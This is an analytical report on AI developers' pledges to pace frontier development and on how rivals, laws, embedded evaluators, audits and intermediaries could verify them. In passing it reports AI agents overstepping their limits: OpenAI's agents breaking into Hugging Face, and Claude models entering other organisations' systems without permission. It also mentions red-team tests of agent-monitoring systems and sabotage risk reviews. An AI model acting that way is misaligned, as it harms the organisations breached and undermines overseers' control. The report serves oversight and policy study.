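Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an attempt to turn the race into an assurance game. Anthropic says it will be careful if everyone else is, and players in such a game need that assurance from one another. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. Suppose there are four careful competitors, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting that evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. A single secretive company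 can therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if that company is careful.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the fewest precautions. Anthropic's only remaining commitment in that case is to copy a competitor's better safeguards if they are affordable. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves it free to pause, but a rival can't rely on it doing so. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches recalls dismissing an Anthropic pledge that depended on every rival making the same pledge. It called this a promise "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never do so.

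The promises to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic uses the term for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' usual progress happens in one. If more computing and better methods normally made models nine times as powerful each year, doubling the pace would mean making them about 81 times as powerful in a year.

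Anthropic has worded this threshold in three ways in less than five months. In February it referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have weakened. Each revision has a sensible explanation, but a competitor trying to predict when Anthropic would slow down would have had to start again after each one.

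Anthropic may be close to the threshold. In November, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, so even a slightly higher estimate from METR would not settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The same month, just before its share sale, Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

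Anthropic decides whether any of the conditions holds, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. It can also change the conditions. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a competitor may get no warning. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth in less than three years.

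### Amodei's pacing plan and the replies

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

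Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September and proposed three steps. Anthropic committed itself to only the first, which was to admit embedded evaluators, and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

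In September, therefore, Anthropic did not promise to slow down. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", but the steps that would limit speed required others to act. He described admitting evaluators as the key step because it makes a later promise about speed easier to check. Anthropic can admit evaluators and still develop AI as fast as before.

Of the other leaders, only Altman made a commitment in reply. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote "we will do the same", according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the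 full plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The exchange between Amodei and Altman is still the nearest thing to the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes. One company made a promise that required a sacrifice and did not depend on anyone else, and its closest rival matched it almost at once. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise has not been fully kept in practice. Both companies have given evaluators access, but not all the access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

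In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If everyone slows down by the same amount, the leader loses less than its rivals because it keeps its position. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want an industry-wide limit. This doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it would be a reason to let somebody else set it.

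### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

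The text fits on one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it hacking into systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
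- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. No company's duties depend on what the others do, so the accord is a set of parallel unilateral commitments. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply in full.

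Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei later wrote that the accord had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, since an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord's wording.

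Earlier incidents probably influenced the section on internal controls. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All three companies therefore promised to prevent failures they already had strong reasons to prevent.

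### What Anthropic did in November, and what it asked of others

Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November went further, because it included steps that slow Anthropic's own work. It also gave a much longer list of requirements that Amodei wants American law to impose on every company at or near the frontier. News reports tended to mix the two, so the table separates them. The table draws on the essay, The Straits Times and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

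| Subject | What Anthropic has done or promised | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and later still if safety work falls short | Officials could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities |
| Using a new model to improve the next | A trial wait of 14 days after training | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend |
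| Release | Paused the general release of new frontier models | Tests and audits by the government or a licensed body, with power to stop a release |
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Every frontier developer would have to admit them |
| Risk assessment | Publishes risk reports under its own policy | Assessments before training and internal use as well as before release, and disclosure of serious incidents |

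Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, so delaying it sets a developer back. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and to fix over 18,000 security problems. It continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time.

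The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building its successor. Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security research during those two weeks. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, 14 days would cover about an eighth of each cycle, and 60 to 90 days would cover between half and three-quarters. Anthropic is asking for a much longer legally required wait than the one it has set itself. This is consistent with its collective-action argument, since a company that waited three months alone could fall behind its competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

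The delays look small beside the slowdown Amodei described in September. He wrote that gaining an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a tenth of a year.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that the public never saw the original November date for pretraining and will not see when it starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The same blog found the delay listed among the risks in Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, which described a postponement of more than a month to protect the model's weights. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal penalties. It also means the company had postponed training before it publicly presented the decision as part of a plan for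 pacing.

Anthropic kept releasing models on schedule after the September essay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, and two more models followed on 9 November. The pause on general release came later that month, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A competitor that watched only Anthropic's releases would have seen no slowdown until then.

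A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They suggested these limits for the world as a whole. OpenAI has not yet matched Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait, although in September it immediately copied a promise to be monitored.

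EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Anyone can check whether the company meets this deadline, but the framework will concern what governments should do, so publishing it will not slow Anthropic's own research.

### How companies kept their earlier promises

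The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from the commitments they made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. Their eight promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on models' limitations and protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft. None concerned the pace of development, but the companies' record of keeping them shows how far a rival could have relied on a company's word.

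Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight promises into specific actions and awarded points where they found public evidence that a company had taken them. On average, companies earned 53% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

The companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise matters for racing because a stolen model can let a less careful developer catch up quickly.

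The study gave credit only for actions that companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Careful companies have the most reason to keep quiet about security, because describing their defences could help a thief. A score could also be too high if a company described a safeguard that hardly works. The study is best read as a measure of what outsiders could verify. By that standard the promise on model weights failed, because rivals could not tell which companies had kept it.

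The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 bear more directly on racing. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The pledge made no exception for competition. The competitor clauses that Google and OpenAI adopted the following year are hard to reconcile with it, although the companies set their own risk levels and so could argue that the clauses are consistent with the pledge.

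Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Several did so only in the final weeks. xAI published a draft, missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing it, and produced a final version in August. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by December 2025, out of 20 signatories. This part of the promise was verifiable, since it is easy to see whether a company has published a framework, but those that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

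Openness about individual models proved harder to judge. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the text was unclear about how soon after a release the information had to appear.

Anthropic has a mixed record of following its own policy. In 2024 it reported several lapses from the policy's first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic deserves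 credit for reporting its own failures, but a competitor would also notice that it responded to a missed deadline by allowing itself more time.

Anthropic has done better with its published safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. It had earlier met two other goals from the same roadmap. Anthropic assessed its own success in each case, and it chose the goals because it thought it could reach them whatever its rivals did. Meeting them shows that it can carry out a safety project on schedule, but is weak evidence of whether it would give up a lead.

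### Which promises the law now backs

Some of these voluntary promises have become legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers, while the European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model there.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce serious risks, usually by following a code of practice that requires a framework |
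| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The California law most clearly changes the status of a safety framework. The state's attorney general can now sue a large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it, or that makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. In Han and colleagues' model, the state would be an outside institution that can punish a broken pledge.

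The $1 million penalty is small, equal to about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it was earning in the first nine months of 2026. The European fine is more serious. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, and the figure will be far higher once the 2026 accounts are complete.

The law also lets companies decide most of what they promise. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but does not set them. If the developer weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully removed its pledge to pause even if the pledge had been part of the framework that the law covers.

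It probably was not, because Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Mowshowitz takes this to show that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another for its real decisions. The commitments about competitors are in the policy that Anthropic calls voluntary, so a rival could not count on a court to enforce them. A deliberately false claim about them might still break the rule against misleading statements.

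An early dispute showed how a developer could benefit from unclear wording in a framework it writes itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

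European law gives companies less freedom. Signatories to the code of practice must assess risks throughout a model's life and report to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act binds both. A developer that dropped its safeguards because a rival had would still have to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk was acceptable.

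None of the three laws requires a developer to wait before training its next model or to stop competing with a careful rival. Nor do they require a developer to keep a promise to match its competitors' precautions after removing that promise from its framework.

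## How could a rival check that a promise is being kept?

The law does little to make developers keep their promises about competing, so a rival that wants to rely on such a promise needs its own way to check it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following good practice. They called a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people could offer evidence for or against it. They looked for that evidence in institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as automatic records of what a system did) and hardware (such as measurements of how much computing a project used). They did not expect certainty and conceded that some important claims are impossible to verify.

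### What there is to check

| Promise | Evidence | Who holds it | How soon a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test a model before release | Dated test results for the model that came out | The developer and any outside tester | Within days if there are no results; months if the tests were poor |
| To keep a safeguard in place | The model's behaviour, monitoring logs and records of changes | Any user, for a public model; only the developer, for an internal one | Days or weeks for a public model; possibly never for an internal one |
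| To stay below a rate of capability growth | Test scores for every internal model over time | The developer | Months |

A promise to test before release is the easiest of these to check. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model, so rivals knew at once that an outsider had tested it. But testing the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

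Rivals can test the safeguards on a public model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Rivals can't test the safeguards on internal models, which outsiders see only by invitation. In the first such exercise that METR lists, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses both times, but each exercise could show the state of the safeguards only for the three weeks it lasted.

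A limit on capability growth is much harder to check, because the evidence lies in secret models and research methods. METR's November study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If Anthropic had promised to stay below twice the earlier rate, this result would not have shown whether it had kept the promise. If the limit had been 1.4 times, Anthropic would clearly have broken it, but rivals would have found out about a year after the faster growth began.

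Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Anthropic also removed much of the detail from the published study. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable concern, because the evidence that would convince a rival to slow down would also help it go faster.

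### Risk reports and audits

For an outside review, a developer writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk of a certain kind, and gives the reviewer both the full text and the version it plans to publish. The reviewer questions the developer, then publishes a judgement of the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed this procedure. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it also assessed whether Anthropic had removed too much from the published version.

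Reviewers sometimes disagree with the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

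That review appeared more than two months after the report, and METR's reviews of two sections of the August report followed in October and November. A delay this long could use up most of the time a rival has to respond usefully. Reviewers also have to take many of the developer's answers on trust, so they can spot a weak argument more easily than a false statement.

An auditor looks for evidence that a company followed a rule. How much a rival should trust the result depends on how closely the auditor looked, so in January 2026 Miles Brundage and others proposed grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time. At the highest, the checks are continuous and should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A promise to test before release might need only a low level, while a speed limit between close rivals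 would need a high one.

The industry has no agreed standards for either kind of check, and the White House accord did not supply any.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, because they would already be inside the company when a breach occurred. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The evaluators would check promises, report incidents, and examine both a developer's training process and its finished products.

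Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations. The money is not a fee for inspecting Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* describes the investment as an agreed commitment, but neither company has publicly bound itself to spend the money.

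Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it thinks pooled or government funds should eventually replace its payments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will work in similar roles with other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

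METR moved into Anthropic's offices in October. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls these agreements pilots. The table compares the main arrangements.

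| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company laptops and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
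| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with code, data and unfinished models that bear on whether models undermine human control | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes for them |
| METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI | METR studies alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Goodfire analyses models during training; Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Public findings, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |

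NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms at Anthropic and describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without permission. The third adds access like an employee's, and only METR has reached it. When Anthropic introduced the Accenture partnership in September, it described evaluators with an employee's access, but by October it was saying that all its partnerships other than the one with METR were early and more limited.

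OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

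Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of embedded evaluators but sees signs of a retreat from Altman's September pledge, because OpenAI presented the programme as part of meeting the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord does not require its other signatories to admit embedded evaluators.

### Can evaluators be independent of the company that lets them in?

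Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Both companies endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators in September, but as late as 5 October they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals.

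Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and METR's terms, announced a week later, contain no veto. Anthropic told Reuters that the account was not true of all its discussions and that it keeps a right of approval only over firms that are new to evaluating its models. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

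A developer can influence a report even without a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that, while writing the report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator that hopes to inspect the whole industry has to consider that risk, which gives developers some influence over the wording of bad news.

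More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under those conditions, evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee from Anthropic to Accenture would meet the last condition. The condition on other business is more awkward for Accenture, because its usual business is helping companies and governments adopt AI.

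David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about funding, but not about friendships and former colleagues, which are hard to avoid in a field this small. In its May review, METR rejected the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's main safety claims, which is better evidence of its independence.

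Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This is a strong objection to treating METR's presence as proof that Anthropic is safe in general, but a weaker one if the six only have to check one precise promise.

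### Employees who report a breach

An employee may notice a broken promise before any evaluator does. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published before embedded evaluation began, argued that whistleblowers were probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company was applying its voluntary safety standards. An employee can report a concern inside the company or to a regulator, which may have the power to demand documents. A rival cannot rely on this, because nobody knows whether or when an employee will speak up.

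OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a dispute over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. Transformer said the policy had few specific protections and that employees' reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against them. Employees who own valuable stock and can be fired at any time have a lot to lose by speaking up.

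Embedded evaluators could give such employees someone to talk to, but OpenAI's current terms make this difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wanted to report OpenAI's conduct would probably not want the company to know about the meeting.

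### Counting computing power and proving facts about training

Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one developer measure in detail how much computing a single project used. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations if they ran at 40% of full speed for 90 days. An auditor can compare the developer's figure with the chips' logs, the electricity bill and the invoices from cloud companies. The bills and invoices are especially useful because the developer did not write them.

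This method works well for checking a promise about a large training run, such as Anthropic's decision not to begin pretraining its next model before January, but poorly for checking a limit on capability growth. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so Anthropic could have kept to a limit on compute growth while its rate of progress doubled.

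Cryptography might let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each saved version, a short code that does not reveal the model but would no longer match if anyone altered that version. Later, an auditor picks several stretches of the run at random and repeats them on a secure computer at the developer's site. Each should reproduce the saved version whose fingerprint was published, allowing for small rounding differences. If 5% of the stretches did not match the developer's account, checking 60 random stretches would reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95).

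In that scheme the auditor still sees parts of the model. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly on numbers that stay hidden. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it is impractical for a frontier training run. Chips that sign a record of what they have run may be more realistic, and Brundage and colleagues recommended work on such security features in 2020. None of the checks Anthropic and OpenAI have described since September relies on any of these schemes. The schemes also cover only the runs a developer declares, so an auditor would still need an account of all the developer's chips to rule out others.

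### How an intermediary could keep the secrets

A rival does not need to know how Anthropic trained a model in order to know whether Anthropic kept a promise about it. A trusted intermediary could examine the secret evidence and pass on only the answer:

1. The developers agree on an exact rule, the evidence needed to check it, and three possible verdicts: "kept", "broken" and "unable to tell".
2. The intermediary places a separate team in each company and forbids the teams to share what they learn.
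3. Each team shows its reasoning to the company it is checking, which can correct mistakes but cannot change the verdict.
4. The rival receives the verdict and a general description of any evidence that the company withheld.

METR tried part of such a check for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Competing developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about the models' capabilities, use and monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies had approved what it could disclose, one public report about them all. It was assessing risk and did not rule on whether any company had broken a promise. If a company can approve each disclosure, it might not approve a finding that it had broken a promise.

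The third verdict, "unable to tell", would stop a company from escaping a bad result by withholding evidence. Apollo similarly insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The developers could agree that two "unable to tell" verdicts in a row count as a breach.

Several protections for trade secrets already exist. METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. METR (2026) also restricts its researchers to transcripts from the models they have permission to see. The companies and evaluators have discussed banning anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The drawback of these restrictions is that two teams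 that cannot compare notes may apply the same rule differently, though this matters less when the rule is more precise.

An intermediary that held several developers' secrets would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, someone stole a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

### One promise, from breach to response

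Suppose two developers each agree that their best internal model's score on a set of secret tests will rise by no more than 5 points in any three months. An intermediary tests both companies' models at the start of each month. If one company breaks the limit, the other may develop as fast as it likes for six months, then both return to the agreement.

On 10 March, A finishes a model that takes its three-month gain to 8 points. The intermediary tests the model on 1 April and has the result a week later. It then repeats the test with new questions, which takes until 22 April, and gives A a week to point out mistakes. On 29 April, 50 days after the breach, it tells B that A has broken the limit, without revealing anything about how A built the model. The threat of six months' racing deters a breach only if the response comes within about three months, assuming the payoffs used earlier to show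 why speed of detection matters and that each month is worth 0.9 of the one before. B still has time to respond within that period, so the arrangement works so far.

Slower checks could ruin the arrangement. If the intermediary visited every three months and took 11 weeks to reach a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic, B might wait more than five months to learn of a broken promise.

The second test takes two weeks, but without it a false alarm would probably cause the agreement to collapse. Suppose a single test wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time. If two companies are each tested 12 times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 71%. If a second, independent test has to confirm the first, the chance falls to about 6%. A margin of error in the limit would also reduce false alarms, but it would let both companies go somewhat faster than they had agreed.

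The intermediary can test only the models it knows about, so it would also need computing records and private conversations with staff. A might dispute the result or end the intermediary's access. The agreement should treat loss of access as a breach, because otherwise B could spend months arguing while A pulled ahead.

B also has to be able to speed up again. If it has moved its researchers to other work and given up some of its computing power, it might need two months to restart. A would then have 110 days before B's response began to hurt it. That is too long for the threat to deter A, even if the intermediary did its job perfectly.

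## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Suppose the two developers in the last example put their agreement in writing. Each would promise to limit its models' progress and accept checks by an intermediary, and would threaten to speed up if the other cheated. Companies that fix prices enforce their deals in much the same way, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists partly to prevent such deals. The developers' wish to prevent a catastrophe would not automatically make their agreement legal.

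### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements per se, meaning without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

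*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a formal agreement to pause could fall under the outright ban, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Courts make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The Court still struck the limit down. AI developers would find this exception harder to claim, because each can sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

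Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges can consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition itself is bad for an industry. Developers who said they had to slow down because competition was making them careless would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

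Safety can count in an agreement's favour if it helps competition. For instance, a shared test that shows buyers which models are reliable encourages companies to compete on reliability. A slowdown that mainly protects people who never buy a model is harder to defend this way. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when outsiders face catastrophic risks, but no company can rely on that.

### From sharing incident reports to limiting progress

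The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. The table gives a rough ranking, assuming the companies have no government order or exemption.

| What competitors agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents and security flaws | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal prices or plans |
| Set common safety tests | Low to moderate | Tests help buyers compare models, but could shut out smaller rivals |
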